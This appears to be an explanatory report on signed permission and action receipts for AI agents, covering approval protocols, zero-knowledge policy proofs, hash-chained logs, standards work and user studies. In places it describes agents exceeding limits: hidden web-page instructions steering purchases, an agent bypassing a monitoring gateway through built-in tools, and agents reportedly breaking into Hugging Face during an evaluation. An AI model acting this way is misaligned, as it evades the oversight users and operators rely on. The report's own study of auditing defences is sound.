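3. Two approvers sign the request on their own devices, ideally after a fingerprint or PIN check. The agent cannot approve its own transfer, and nobody can fill both places.
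4. The system accepts the approval once, and only for that exact amount and recipient.

In Schrock's scheme, the organisation also keeps a signed directory of approvers' keys to show whose key signed, and each receipt includes proof that the key is in it. The company that runs the approval service must not control this directory alone, because it could then register its own key under an approver's name.

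Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, has published mathematical models of the approval process. Automated checks confirm that nobody in these models can reuse an approval, approve their own request, or skip a step. The models don't yet cover the key directory, the log, or approval by several people, all important parts of the design, and they cannot show that a real installation enforces the rules.

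Enforcement depends on who does the checking. In Schrock's strongest arrangement, the bank refuses any transfer that lacks valid approval. Software between the agent and the bank gives weaker protection, because whoever controls that software can bypass it. Similarly, Nelson's protocol has the agent check the delegation receipt, so an operator could ignore the receipt. A railway could prevent this by doing the check itself.

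*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, September 2026), a paper by executives of the company ChainIT, describes the Authority Protocol, which combines standing limits with approval of specific transactions. The protocol would keep a permanent record of who gave the agent its authority, for what purpose, with which sellers, and up to what limit per purchase and in total. The agent could act alone within those limits. A new payee, a larger amount or an irreversible payment method would require someone with the right authority to approve the exact transaction using biometrics.

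The Authority Protocol also prevents agents from spending the same budget twice. Two agents that share $200 might each try to buy a $150 ticket at the same moment. If both check the balance before either pays, both purchases seem affordable. The protocol reserves $150 for whichever request it handles first, which leaves $50, so the other request fails. The system then issues the successful agent a credential that works once, for that exact purchase. ChainIT signs the credentials with its keys, so the seller has to trust ChainIT as well as the buyer.

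| Design | Who signs | What the signature or credential covers | Must someone approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation receipt | The user | Permitted actions, prohibitions, dates and a hash of the operator's instructions | No |
| AP2 Intent Mandate | The user | Conditions for a purchase | No |
| AP2 Cart Mandate | The user | Exact items and price | Yes |
| OAuth | Usually the account provider, after the user consents | What an app may do with the account | No |
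| Schrock's receipt | One or more approvers in an organisation | One exact action | Yes |
| Authority Protocol | ChainIT, for its credentials | One exact transaction | Only outside the agent's limits |

### Proving permission without revealing it

All these designs could reveal more than the user wants. A railway that knows the user will pay up to $200 has a reason to offer a ticket at $199. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that the agent use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its request meets the policy without revealing private details such as the spending limit. Their full model requires four facts to hold together:

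$$R = \text{BindPrincipal} \land \text{BindRequest} \land \text{BindContext} \land \text{SatisfyPolicy}$$

The proof must come from this agent, concern this request, apply in these circumstances, and show that the request satisfies the policy. If the formula omitted the request, an agent could obtain a proof for a $145 ticket and use it to buy a $450 one. A nonce and a time limit prevent anyone from reusing the proof.

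The researchers built a prototype of part of this model. It ties the proof to an agent and a hash of its plan, but does not yet cover the circumstances. It also checks a policy that the developers wrote into the proof system, so changing the policy requires new code. The proof method needs a trusted setup, which means that whoever generates the system's keys must do so honestly. Nobody independent has audited the system.

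In 20 runs on an ordinary desktop computer, the prototype took an average of 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 milliseconds to check one, both including startup time. Each proof was 805 bytes. Creating a proof was far faster than it is for a language model's computation because the policy needed only 531 equations. The tests used a single policy, so they do not show how these times and the proof size would grow with more complicated rules.

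*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) shows how to translate a written rule into equations that a proof system can use. Each part of the rule becomes a number that is zero when the action complies and positive when it does not. A requirement that two values be equal becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

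Suppose the policy is "buy a train ticket for no more than $200", and train tickets have product code 7. For a whole-dollar price $p$ and product code $a$, the rule becomes

$$V = (a - 7)^2 + r(p)$$

where $r(p)$ is 0 if the price is below 201 and 1 otherwise. A $145 train ticket gives 0, so it complies. A $260 train ticket gives 1. A $145 hotel room with product code 9 gives 4. The agent then proves that the result is zero, and the proof can keep the price limit hidden.

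A proof of this kind shows that the request met the policy. A separate record of the action is needed to show that the agent then carried out the same request. The proof also does not show whether the policy was the right one. Gabbay says, as do Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, that a valid proof may rest on a rule that does not express what someone intended.

### When the signed scope is not what the user meant

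In every design here, an agent can stay within its signed permission and still do something the user did not want. Suppose the agent buys a non-refundable $198 ticket for a train at 5 a.m., when a $90 train at 9 a.m. would have suited the user's calendar better. The signature is valid, the price is within the limit and the agent acted before Friday, but the user did not want this ticket. Nelson acknowledges this "semantic gap" and gives the example of a user who allows an agent to write to a calendar but does not want it to delete every event.

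The user could add conditions on departure times, refunds and changes. But they would have to foresee each problem, and some wishes, such as "a sensible connection", are hard to turn into fixed rules. Very detailed conditions would also defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

Nelson's main answer is to base the receipt on a trial run. The agent attempts the task in a simulation that returns made-up data, so it cannot send a real email or spend real money. The software records every operation the agent attempts, drafts a list of permissions, and writes a summary in plain language. It flags risky operations, including payments and deletions, and suggests prohibiting dangerous operations that the agent did not attempt. The user can edit the list before signing.

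A trial run is probably better than asking users to guess which permissions an agent needs. It would often catch an agent that asked for access to email and never used it. But it only shows what the agent does, which may not be what the user wants. If the agent searches all the user's email for a discount code, the draft will include permission to read email, and the user may assume that buying a ticket requires it.

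A few trials may also miss permissions that the agent needs only occasionally. If it needs to change a booking in one task out of 20, there is a 60% chance that none of ten independent trials will require this. The agent would then have to stop and ask during a real task. An operator could also design an agent to behave better in simulations than with real accounts.

The draft further weakens this safeguard by letting the operator review the permissions instead of the user. It also describes a mode that runs the trial and approves the result automatically, so the receipt could authorise whatever the agent did during the trial.

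Plain-language summaries have a different weakness, because the receipt has no required field for them. Suppose the summary reads "Buy one train ticket" but the permissions allow any number of bookings. The signature covers the permissions, and the receipt may contain no evidence of what the user read. A developer could include the summary in an optional field, which would at least preserve evidence of the mismatch for a later dispute.

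Schrock treats misleading displays as the gravest risk to a signed approval. Schrock proposes that the approval screen must draw its contents from the exact data that the approver signs. For valuable transactions, the proposal adds that the signature should also cover the screen's layout, and that the approver should see the amount and recipient on a separate display that the approval service does not control. These measures would make deception harder, but a tired approver could still sign without reading.

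There is little evidence for trial runs and summaries. Nelson reports that the prototype's trial-run software passes its tests, but gives no results from users. The draft includes sample output from an email assistant with 47 observed operations, but as an illustration, not an experiment. A better test would be to show people a summary, have them sign, and then ask them whether the receipt permits particular actions. Comparing their answers with the software's decisions would show how often people misunderstand what they have signed.

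Some unwanted actions come from instructions the user didn't give. A web page might contain hidden text that tells the agent to buy a ticket from a particular seller, and the purchase could fall within the receipt's limits. Nelson lets users list the sources from which an agent may take instructions, so the software could refuse this request. However, a request passes this check if it has no label naming its source, and it may be hard to work out which of the many texts a model has read led to an action.

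The protocol also gives each session a trust score, which starts at 100 and falls when the software detects suspicious behaviour. With the suggested settings, the software suspends the session when the score drops below 10, but each detection of hidden instructions lowers it by only 0.8 points, so suspension would take 113 such detections. A separate risk score for each action can trigger a request for the user's approval, in many cases after a single detection. Nelson does not report how accurately the software detects such attacks.

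Asking the user before an important action is a more reliable safeguard, as long as the requests stay rare. Nelson warns that an operator could wear users down with constant requests for micro-receipts. Schrock recommends requesting approval only for infrequent, high-risk actions and watching for signs that people are approving without reading, such as very fast signatures or no refusals. Blackburn and colleagues argue that confirming every transaction would make delegation meaningless.

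For the train ticket, a sensible compromise would be to let the agent read the calendar and search for trains by itself, then ask the user to approve one exact ticket. The approval screen should show the price, departure time and refund terms, so the user can reject a 5 a.m. train before paying.

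## Records of permission decisions and of the actions that followed

A user's signed grant sets limits in advance but doesn't record what the agent did afterward. A decision receipt is a signed record that a policy checker allowed or refused a requested action. An execution receipt records that an action ran and what it returned. If a $450 train ticket appears on the user's card, the decision receipt can show whether the agent asked to buy it and whether the checker allowed it, and the execution receipt can show whether the purchase went through.

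### What a decision receipt contains

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a format for decision receipts. Farley works at ScopeBlind, which publishes software that issues them. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, and version 03 dates from August 2026.

Farley designed the format mainly for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP has no access control or auditing of its own. The checker therefore runs as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tools. When the agent asks to delete a lunch from the user's calendar, the request goes to the proxy, which compares it with the operator's policy and either forwards it or refuses it. In both cases the proxy signs a receipt. For the lunch, it might contain:

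| Field | Example | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Access decision | Yes |
| Tool | delete_calendar_event | Yes |
| Decision | Deny | Yes |
| Time and issuer | Tuesday 10:02; the proxy's key name | Yes |
| Reason | The policy blocks this tool | No |
| Trust level the agent has, and the level it needs | "signed-known"; "privileged" | No |
| Policy hash | A hash of the rules in force | No |
| Session | A random label | No |
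| Link | A hash of the previous receipt | No |

The decision can also be "rate_limit", when the agent has made too many requests, or "require_approval", when the proxy holds the request for a person to decide.

The receipt leaves out the details of the request, such as a train ticket's price and destination, because the draft bans raw prompts and tool arguments to protect privacy. A receipt for the $450 ticket might therefore show only that the checker allowed "book_train". The issuer can include an optional hash of the details, which anyone who kept the details can check against their copy. Without the hash, the receipt cannot settle a dispute about the price. Farley defines a separate receipt for spending, which gives the amount but has no field for the seller. It gives the share of the budget the agent has used only as a range, such as 25–75%, so that the seller cannot work out the limit.

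The policy hash identifies the rules the checker reports applying. To compute it, the software lists every policy file with its name and its own hash, then hashes the list. Hashing the joined contents of the files would be ambiguous, because files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as files containing "a" and "bc". Anyone can recompute the policy hash if the issuer publishes the files. Otherwise, Farley considers it only a label, since a reader would have to take the issuer's word for which rules it stands for.

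The draft requires the person checking a receipt to use this hash to compare it with the policy currently in force. That makes sense for a permission someone wants to use now, but it works badly in an audit, because a receipt from last year should match last year's policy. Farley applies a suggested 24-hour age limit only to receipts in live use, but does not make the same distinction when checking the policy.

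### Permission and performance

Version 03 warns that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance". Suppose the proxy allows a $145 booking, but the railway's server is down and the agent gives up. The user then has a valid "allow" receipt but no ticket, and anyone who treated the receipt as proof of purchase would look for a payment that was never made.

Conversely, a missing execution receipt does not prove that the checker blocked the action. The proxy might have forwarded the booking and then crashed before it could record the result. Even a "deny" receipt may not prove that the action was blocked, because ScopeBlind's software has a log-only mode in which it presumably records refusals without enforcing them.

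An execution receipt fills this gap by linking the earlier decision to the result the proxy observed. The proxy issues it after the tool responds. For the train booking, the receipt could show that the railway's server returned "booked" two seconds after the proxy forwarded the request. This is still second-hand evidence of the booking, because the proxy receives only the server's response.

Farley's draft defines six types of receipt, but none for execution. It says readers can recognise an execution receipt by two optional fields, the tool's running time and whether the agent was in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach). But elsewhere the draft defines the sandbox field as describing the moment of the decision, and a sample receipt for starting an agent also contains it. Software that relied on this field could mistake a decision for a completed action. Version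 02 of the draft, from June 2026, had no section on the difference between decisions and executions, so software built for that version may not distinguish between them.

### Keys from outside the receipt

As with Nelson's delegation receipts, a public key inside a receipt proves little, because a forger could change a "deny" to an "allow", sign the edited receipt with a new key, and enclose the matching public key. Farley calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance.

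The person checking must therefore get the public key from somewhere else. They could download it from the issuer's website over an authenticated connection or use a copy they saved earlier. Farley added this rule in version 02, after public testing of version 01 exposed the problem.

In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), every receipt contains the public key, but the reader must compare it with a key obtained independently. A reader who skips this step learns only that the receipts are consistent with each other, not who wrote them.

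### Evidence from the receipt's own issuer

Farley's format has an optional field for the evidence behind a decision. Before allowing the train booking, the checker might record there that it had confirmed the user's identity, citing the user's bank as the source. However, the issuer controls everything in the field and could name any bank.

The evidence counts as independent only if the bank signs it and the reader verifies that signature with a key obtained from outside the receipt. The reader also needs a reason to believe that the issuer doesn't control the bank's key. Otherwise the issuer could sign the evidence with its own key, or create a second key and call it the bank's. An issuer's signature on its own evidence adds nothing, because the issuer already vouched for the same claim when it signed the receipt.

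A signature from the bank would cover only the claim about the user, with a date and a reference. It would not cover the tool or the decision, so even a genuine signature would not show that the bank had approved the purchase. The receipt issuer could attach the same signed claim to many receipts, including some for purchases the bank knew nothing about. Readers have to judge whether the claim is recent enough and relevant to the action.

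### Removing a receipt from a chain

A hash chain, like the one AEX uses for the pieces of a reply, makes it harder to delete receipts unnoticed. In Farley's format, each receipt contains the hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature. Suppose the train agent's session produced these five receipts:

| Receipt | Request | Decision | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar | Allow | None |
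| 2 | Search for trains | Allow | Hash of receipt 1 |
| 3 | Delete a lunch | Deny | Hash of receipt 2 |
| 4 | Book a $145 train | Allow | Hash of receipt 3 |
| 5 | Book a $450 train | Allow | Hash of receipt 4 |

If someone removes receipt 3, receipt 4 follows receipt 2 but still contains the hash of receipt 3. The hashes don't match, so the reader knows something is missing. If someone removes receipt 5, the latest one, the hashes in the other four still match, because the checker wrote those receipts before receipt 5 existed and none of them refers to it. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

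The chain reveals the loss of receipt 3 only if the person who removed it does not have the signing key. Sahu acknowledges that someone with the key can edit the history and re-sign it from that point on. In the example, they would delete receipt 3, put the hash of receipt 2 into receipt 4, update receipt 5 to match, and re-sign both. The operator often runs the checker and so has the key. A chain alone therefore protects the records against outsiders but gives the user little protection against the operator unless someone else already has a copy of the original chain.

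Farley makes both the link and the policy hash optional. Version 04 of a stricter profile of Farley's format (Gomes Marques, 2026) requires both and adds a section on anchoring, which means tying the chain to a record kept elsewhere.

### Committing to the count

The issuer can protect the end of the chain by signing a short statement that gives the number of receipts and the hash of the last one. A reader who has the statement signed after receipt 5 but receives only four receipts knows that one is missing. The statement also exposes re-signing, because a rewritten chain would end in a different hash.

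The statement has to be somewhere the operator cannot change it, such as the user's phone or an auditor's server. If it is stored beside the receipts, the operator can delete both. Farley forbids checking software from reporting a set of receipts as complete without such a statement. The software should report only that nobody has altered the receipts it received.

If the issuer sends these statements every hour, the operator can still discard receipts issued since the last one. Sending a statement to the user's phone after every purchase would close most of this gap and require little data, since a count and a hash take up less space than a text message.

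*Mandato* and *Agent Flight Recorder* combine a chain with regular outside commitments. *Mandato* (2026) groups records in Merkle trees, then seals and timestamps the root hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends an earlier design that puts the commitments on a blockchain. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this is true only of decisions that the software recorded.

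### What a transparency log adds

The issuer can also register its receipts, or just the latest hash, in a public transparency log, which dates each entry independently. Farley describes a trial that submitted receipts to Rekor, a public log for software signatures, to stop operators from backdating them.

Birkholz and colleagues provide a general design for such logs in the IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) architecture. An issuer can encrypt a statement before registering it, so the record need not reveal which train the user took. The log checks each statement's issuer and outer details against its own rules before accepting it. Issuers can also label statements with a subject, such as one agent, so readers can find everything registered about that agent. The standard covers only software supply chains, but Sahu lists several individual drafts that apply the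 architecture to AI agents.

A log contains only the receipts submitted to it. If the operator registers receipts 1 to 4 but withholds receipt 5, the log will be incomplete. Searching by subject label won't find the missing receipt, because the search returns only what the issuer registered under that label.

The operator could also show the user and the auditor different histories. The user might get a chain of five receipts and the auditor a chain of four, each with valid signatures and its own signed count. Neither would see anything wrong. To catch this, they would have to compare their chains or require the operator to use a single log that outside witnesses check. Farley's format does not provide for either.

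### Comparing the receipts with another record

A missing receipt is easiest to discover when someone else has recorded the same action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show how this works. A firm claims that a person approves every external email sent by its AI agent. To make the claim testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments in March 2026 and compares three records:

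- the agent's own log of what it sent
- the authorization server's list of approvals, each for a particular recipient and attachment
- the mail gateway's list of deliveries, which covers every external email because all of them must pass through it

For one email, the three records agree. A user approved it at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered it to the approved recipient with the approved attachment. For a second email, the agent's log shows that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's list is complete, this email disproves the claim. For a third, the agent's log lacks the identifier needed to match the records, and the firm has lost the server's entries for that hour, so nobody can now tell whether the email was approved.

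To confirm the claim, an auditor must match every email delivered in March to an approval, and a single unapproved email disproves it. If the agent sent an email without logging it, signing and chaining the log would not add the missing entry, so the auditor needs the gateway's list to find that email.

All three records in this example come from the firm itself. Using different departments' systems makes it harder for one faulty program or employee to hide an email, but an outsider still has to trust the firm.

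### Receipts signed by the service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service the agent uses should sign the receipt. For the train ticket, this would be the railway. Figuera calls such records receiver-attested, because the party that receives the request vouches for it. The protocol, Sello, works like this:

1. The user creates a pair of encryption keys. The agent's access token contains the public key, and the token's issuer signs the token so that the agent cannot substitute another key.
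2. The agent sends the railway its booking request and the token.
3. The railway carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result, and the time.
4. The railway encrypts the receipt with the user's public key, signs it with its own private key, and submits it to a public log.
5. The user searches the log for receipts with the hash of the token, checks the signatures and the log's proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

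The agent and its operator do not have the railway's signing key, so they cannot forge or alter a receipt. The receipt's contents are hidden from the public log. The receipt also records what the railway did with the request, which a proxy on the operator's side can only report second-hand.

The public log also limits the damage if someone steals the railway's key. A thief could write any date in a forged receipt, but could not change when the log received it. The user's software rejects any receipt signed with the stolen key if the log received it after the railway cancelled the key. Forgeries that the log received before the cancellation would still pass.

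Figuera used a laptop to measure the size of receipts and the time they take to process. A receipt takes up 467 bytes. Creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. A user could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real one. A railway could submit the receipt after replying to the agent, so this delay need not hold up the booking.

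The cost is therefore unlikely to stop a railway from issuing receipts, but the railway has no particular reason to start. Figuera says that adoption in 2026 is zero. Payment systems could create an incentive by settling only purchases that come with a receipt. Until something like this happens, the user has to rely on records from the operator's side.

The railway is also not a neutral witness, because it may want to keep the $450. In Sello, the agent does not sign its request, so a dishonest railway with a valid token could invent a request. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a genuine purchase might also leave a receipt from a payment company. A record from the agent's side would help too. The operator and the railway often have opposing interests in a dispute, so a railway receipt that matches the operator's record is much stronger evidence than either alone.

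Sello gives only limited assurance that the user has found every receipt. If the log holds 20 matching receipts and returns ten, each of the ten will pass every check. Rekor may not be able to search by token hash, so it might miss some receipts even if its operator is honest. The user could download the entire log and search it themselves, or ask services to submit each receipt to several logs. The log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the first version of Sello does not include this.

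The design also reveals some information. Anyone can see which service signed each entry and which entries share a token, so an observer could learn that one unnamed user's agent contacts a clinic every Monday. Someone who obtained the token could tell which user the entries belonged to but still could not read them.

### Two other designs

Sahu's draft (version 00, August 2026) puts the attempted action, the policy decision and the outcome in a single record. The checking software beside the agent signs the record, which includes a hash of the exact bytes of the previous one, so programs that format data differently will still agree on the link. Anyone with the records and the right public key can check them offline. The draft leaves signed counts for a later version, so a missing last record cannot yet be detected.

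Readers of Sahu's single record can still confuse permission for an action with the action itself. The draft's two sample records concern an attempt to publish a software package. The first shows a policy decision, and the second shows a user's approval 12 seconds later. Both have "success" set to true, but neither shows that the agent then published the package. A reader has to check each record's type to see what succeeded.

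*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) checks an agent's requests on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change the policy. Checking a request took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The software records each decision in a numbered hash chain, and operators can copy the latest hash to an outside log. It can delete old message contents without breaking the chain because the links depend on hashes of the contents, but those hashes could still reveal a short message.

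aiAuthZ also issues receipts as QR codes, which people can forward as images. In tests, an average of 94% remained readable and valid after changes such as compression, resizing and cropping, and the software accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key. But whoever checks these codes needs the same secret key that created them, and could therefore forge one. Kodathala acknowledges that they do not give third parties the kind of proof that a public-key signature does. They also cover the user's message, not the tool call that followed. A code could prove to the gateway's owner that the user wrote "buy me a train ticket", but not that the gateway allowed a $450 booking.

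| Design | Who vouches for the record | What it covers | What could reveal a missing last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | Whoever runs the proxy | The decision | An outside count and hash |
| Sahu | The checking software beside the agent | The attempt, the decision and the outcome | An outside count and hash, planned for a later version |
| aiAuthZ's log | Whoever runs the gateway | The decision | The latest hash, if the operator copied it elsewhere |
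| Sello | The service that received the request | The request, the response and the result | A search of the full log, if the service submitted the record |

### Actions outside the recorded path

A proxy or gateway can record only the requests that pass through it. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in file, web and command-line tools still enabled alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The gateway's chain would still have passed every integrity check, because nobody had removed anything from it. Agents also exceed their intended limits, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

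According to Sahu, an operator may therefore claim that nobody has altered the log since the software wrote it, but not that the log records everything the agent did.

Operators can make the recorded path harder to avoid. Kodathala provides a program that checks an agent's settings for overlapping tools, and a network configuration that forces all outgoing traffic through the gateway. The strongest measure is to keep passwords and access keys on the gateway, which uses them only after it has allowed a request. An agent without the railway password could not book a ticket through the user's account by another route, unless it could also control a browser in which the user was already logged in.

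Receiver-attested receipts cover more of these cases because the railway signs for what reaches it by any route. But the railway needs the agent's token to know whose key to use, so a purchase through the ordinary website would produce no receipt. The payment would still appear on the user's card statement, so comparing the statement with the receipts is a simple way to find purchases that bypassed the checker. This comparison would not reveal a deleted calendar entry or an email that the agent should not have sent.

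## Who issues receipts, who checks them and what the law requires

A signed record helps the dishwasher buyer only if a company in the chain issues it and someone checks it. Much of the available information about who issues or checks these records comes from people who make receipt software.

### Software that issues or reads receipts

A few specialist services, such as Tinfoil and Phala, give customers signed evidence about the machines they use. The evidence on whether the largest providers do the same is indirect. Hive's gateway calls Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google directly, and Hive says these providers do not sign its receipts. They could still have other arrangements with particular customers.

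Farley publishes a list of 11 pieces of software that handle decision receipts for agents. Eight are Farley's own projects. Some of these are named after well-known products, such as Google's Agent Development Kit and LangChain, because they are plug-ins for those products, which does not mean that Google or LangChain issues receipts. Of the other three, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit reads receipts but does not sign them, Amazon's Cedar evaluates policies without producing receipts, and the Rekor log has stored some receipts in a trial. The list therefore contains no independent issuer, although Farley also mentions a test that combined eight receipts from ScopeBlind's software and a separate project, Agent Passport System.

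Farley reports over 10,000 downloads a month across the packages, but this is a poor measure of use because automated systems often download the same package every time they rebuild a program. Michael Msebenzi, an outside reviewer, built a separate verifier from version 02 of the draft, which is a better sign of use. His work exposed contradictory instructions about which bytes to sign, which Farley says version 03 corrects.

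Receipts from different vendors may not work together even when they share a format. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026, version 08, 31 August) builds on Farley's format but encodes signatures differently and links receipts by a different rule. A checker that followed Farley's rules strictly could reject a genuine receipt from Gomes Marques's company, Asqav.

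### What has reached a standards group

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A draft gains standing when an IETF working group adopts it, because the group then takes over the text, but adoption doesn't mean the group has approved the contents.

The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) has adopted one draft about agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent can prove its identity and get access to services using existing standards such as OAuth, but it does not define a receipt. The draft has authors from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, which makes large companies more likely to use the result.

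A second effort, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is closer to receipts. It calls for records that connect what a user intended, what the user authorised and what the agent did. In May 2026, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) asked IETF participants to comment on a charter for a working group on this problem. The group is only proposed, so the architecture remains an individual draft unless the IETF adopts it.

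Payments have the most commercial support. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for working to replace passwords, has a working group on agent-initiated purchases, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Google has contributed AP2, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework for user authorisation. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group on how agents authenticate. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the groups' announcement to 28 April.

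| Design | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | Individual Internet-Draft | Which model files produced a reply |
| Nelson's delegation receipts | Individual Internet-Draft | What a user allowed |
| Farley's decision receipts | Individual Internet-Draft | What a policy checker decided |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Individual Internet-Draft; working group proposed in May 2026 | Connecting permission with action |
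| Kasselman and colleagues' draft | Adopted by an IETF working group | An agent's identity and access |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Contributed to a FIDO working group | Permission to pay |

Nelson and Farley both label their drafts "informational", so the drafts would not become internet standards even if the IETF published them. Gomes Marques's draft also has to wait for Farley's, because the IETF's publisher will not release a document that depends on an unfinished one.

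The most widely backed work covers what an agent is authorized to do. Buyers may therefore get a standard record of an agent's permission to make a purchase well before they get a standard record of which model recommended the product.

### Whether people notice security signals

Customers might ignore receipts even if every reply came with one. The following studies involve similar evidence shown to ordinary people in web browsers, in messaging apps and on labelled photographs, but none involves AI receipts.

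The largest study concerned extended-validation certificates, which link a website to a legally registered company. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address, partly so that people might notice its absence on a fake site. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid the name from 1% of users of the standard version of Google Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. Most of the data came from two weeks in January 2019:

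| Behaviour on sites with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, as a share of page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved card | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Ended the visit by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. For forms, the results are precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points unlikely. Users clicked on the company name more often when it was shown, perhaps by accident or out of curiosity, but its absence did not make them noticeably more careful. People who couldn't see the name visited one of the 20 most popular sites less often, and this difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

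The experiment hid the name on genuine sites where nothing else looked suspicious, so it does not show how people react to an obvious fake. Sites that look normal are the more useful case for receipts, though, because a reply from a substitute model may also look normal.

Thompson and colleagues then showed PayPal or HSBC login pages to 1,242 people in the United States and Britain. Some versions showed the wrong country, such as Russia, beside the company name. At most 8% of people in any group mentioned anything odd about the country, and the wrong country had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in. In another survey of over 1,000 people, several ways of emphasising a suspicious web address also made no significant difference.

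Google later moved the company name into a panel that users have to open. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, which explains the decision, acknowledges that no single study proves such indicators useless. But a small "verified model" badge beside a chatbot's reply would also protect customers only if they noticed when it was missing.

Checking an encryption key takes more effort. Secure messaging apps rely on the company's server to distribute keys, and users can compare a code to check that nobody has substituted one. In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues asked pairs of acquaintances to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, and to confirm that they were talking to each other. Twelve pairs received a general warning about threats. Another 24 pairs were also told that they needed to compare keys, but not where to find them.

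The first group completed the check in 14% of attempts, and the second in 79%. Most pairs in the first group tried something more natural, such as a video call or a question that only their friend could answer. In the second group, success ranged from 63% on Messenger to 96% on Viber, which guides users through a phone call. Finding the check took 3.2 minutes on average, and completing it took another 7.8. Many participants complained about the length of the code, and some took shortcuts.

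The study was small and recruited through flyers around one university, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, few people are likely to spend 11 minutes on each chatbot reply. A buyer who had to compare a 64-digit model hash by eye would have much the same difficulty, and would also have to find a trustworthy hash to compare it with.

### Mistaking a valid label for a true claim

People can also notice a signal and misunderstand it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records of how someone made or edited a photograph or video. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed a simulated social media feed to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how much they trusted each item and how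 accurate its claim seemed, then rated the items again after seeing the feed with records of where they came from.

The records often helped participants doubt deceptive items, especially images that combined several photographs. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some also stopped believing honest items. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Changing the wording and design of the labels made no significant difference.

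Two of the researchers worked at Adobe and one at the BBC, and both organizations helped start the projects behind C2PA. The researchers had an interest in finding that credentials work, so their evidence of confusion is fairly persuasive. The before-and-after design is a weakness because seeing the same feed twice may itself have made people more suspicious.

Model receipts seem likely to cause the same confusion. A customer might think a valid receipt means the dishwasher's dimensions are correct, though the receipt doesn't verify them. Another might distrust a good answer because the connection failed before its receipt arrived.

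Marketing could make this worse. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that C2PA's promoters have sometimes overstated what its signatures deliver, and notes that the standard was not designed to determine whether media is authentic. Credentials are also often lost. Screenshots and most ways of uploading an image remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A receipt stored beside a chatbot's reply would be just as easy to lose when someone copied the text into an email.

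*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says such signals are currently displayed inconsistently and recommends more research on how people understand them. A useful experiment on receipts would be to show customers replies with valid, missing and failed receipts and ask them what each one proved.

### Checking on the customer's behalf

These results are a reason to make the checks automatic. The shopping app could verify the signature, compare the hashes and look up the model without showing the buyer, then stop the purchase if a check failed. Thompson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for browsers, with a full-page warning that interrupts the user when something is wrong.

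The operator usually writes the app that checks the receipts. An operator that secretly chose a cheaper model could also make the app report every receipt as valid. Buyers would be safer with software from someone else, such as the maker of their phone or browser, that uses reference values from a source the operator does not control.

The software also needs to treat a missing receipt differently from a failed one. As long as few services issue receipts, a warning for every missing one would appear constantly, and people would learn to dismiss it. A sensible rule would be to warn when a provider that promised receipts fails to supply one, or when a receipt contradicts the reply.

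A shop or bank can enforce the check by refusing an agent's action unless it comes with a valid receipt. Gomes Marques calls such a party an "acceptor". The buyer then doesn't have to notice a missing or invalid receipt. This works well for payments, where the bank can withhold the money, but no similar party checks the text of a reply before the buyer reads it.

To have past actions checked, a company could give an auditor the receipts, the public keys and the policies in force at the time. Gomes Marques calls this bundle an "audit pack". An auditor can spend hours on questions that a buyer wouldn't investigate, including whether a policy allowed too much. Someone has to pay for that work, so audits seem more practical for a company's whole service than for a single disputed purchase.

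### Logging and disclosure under the EU AI Act

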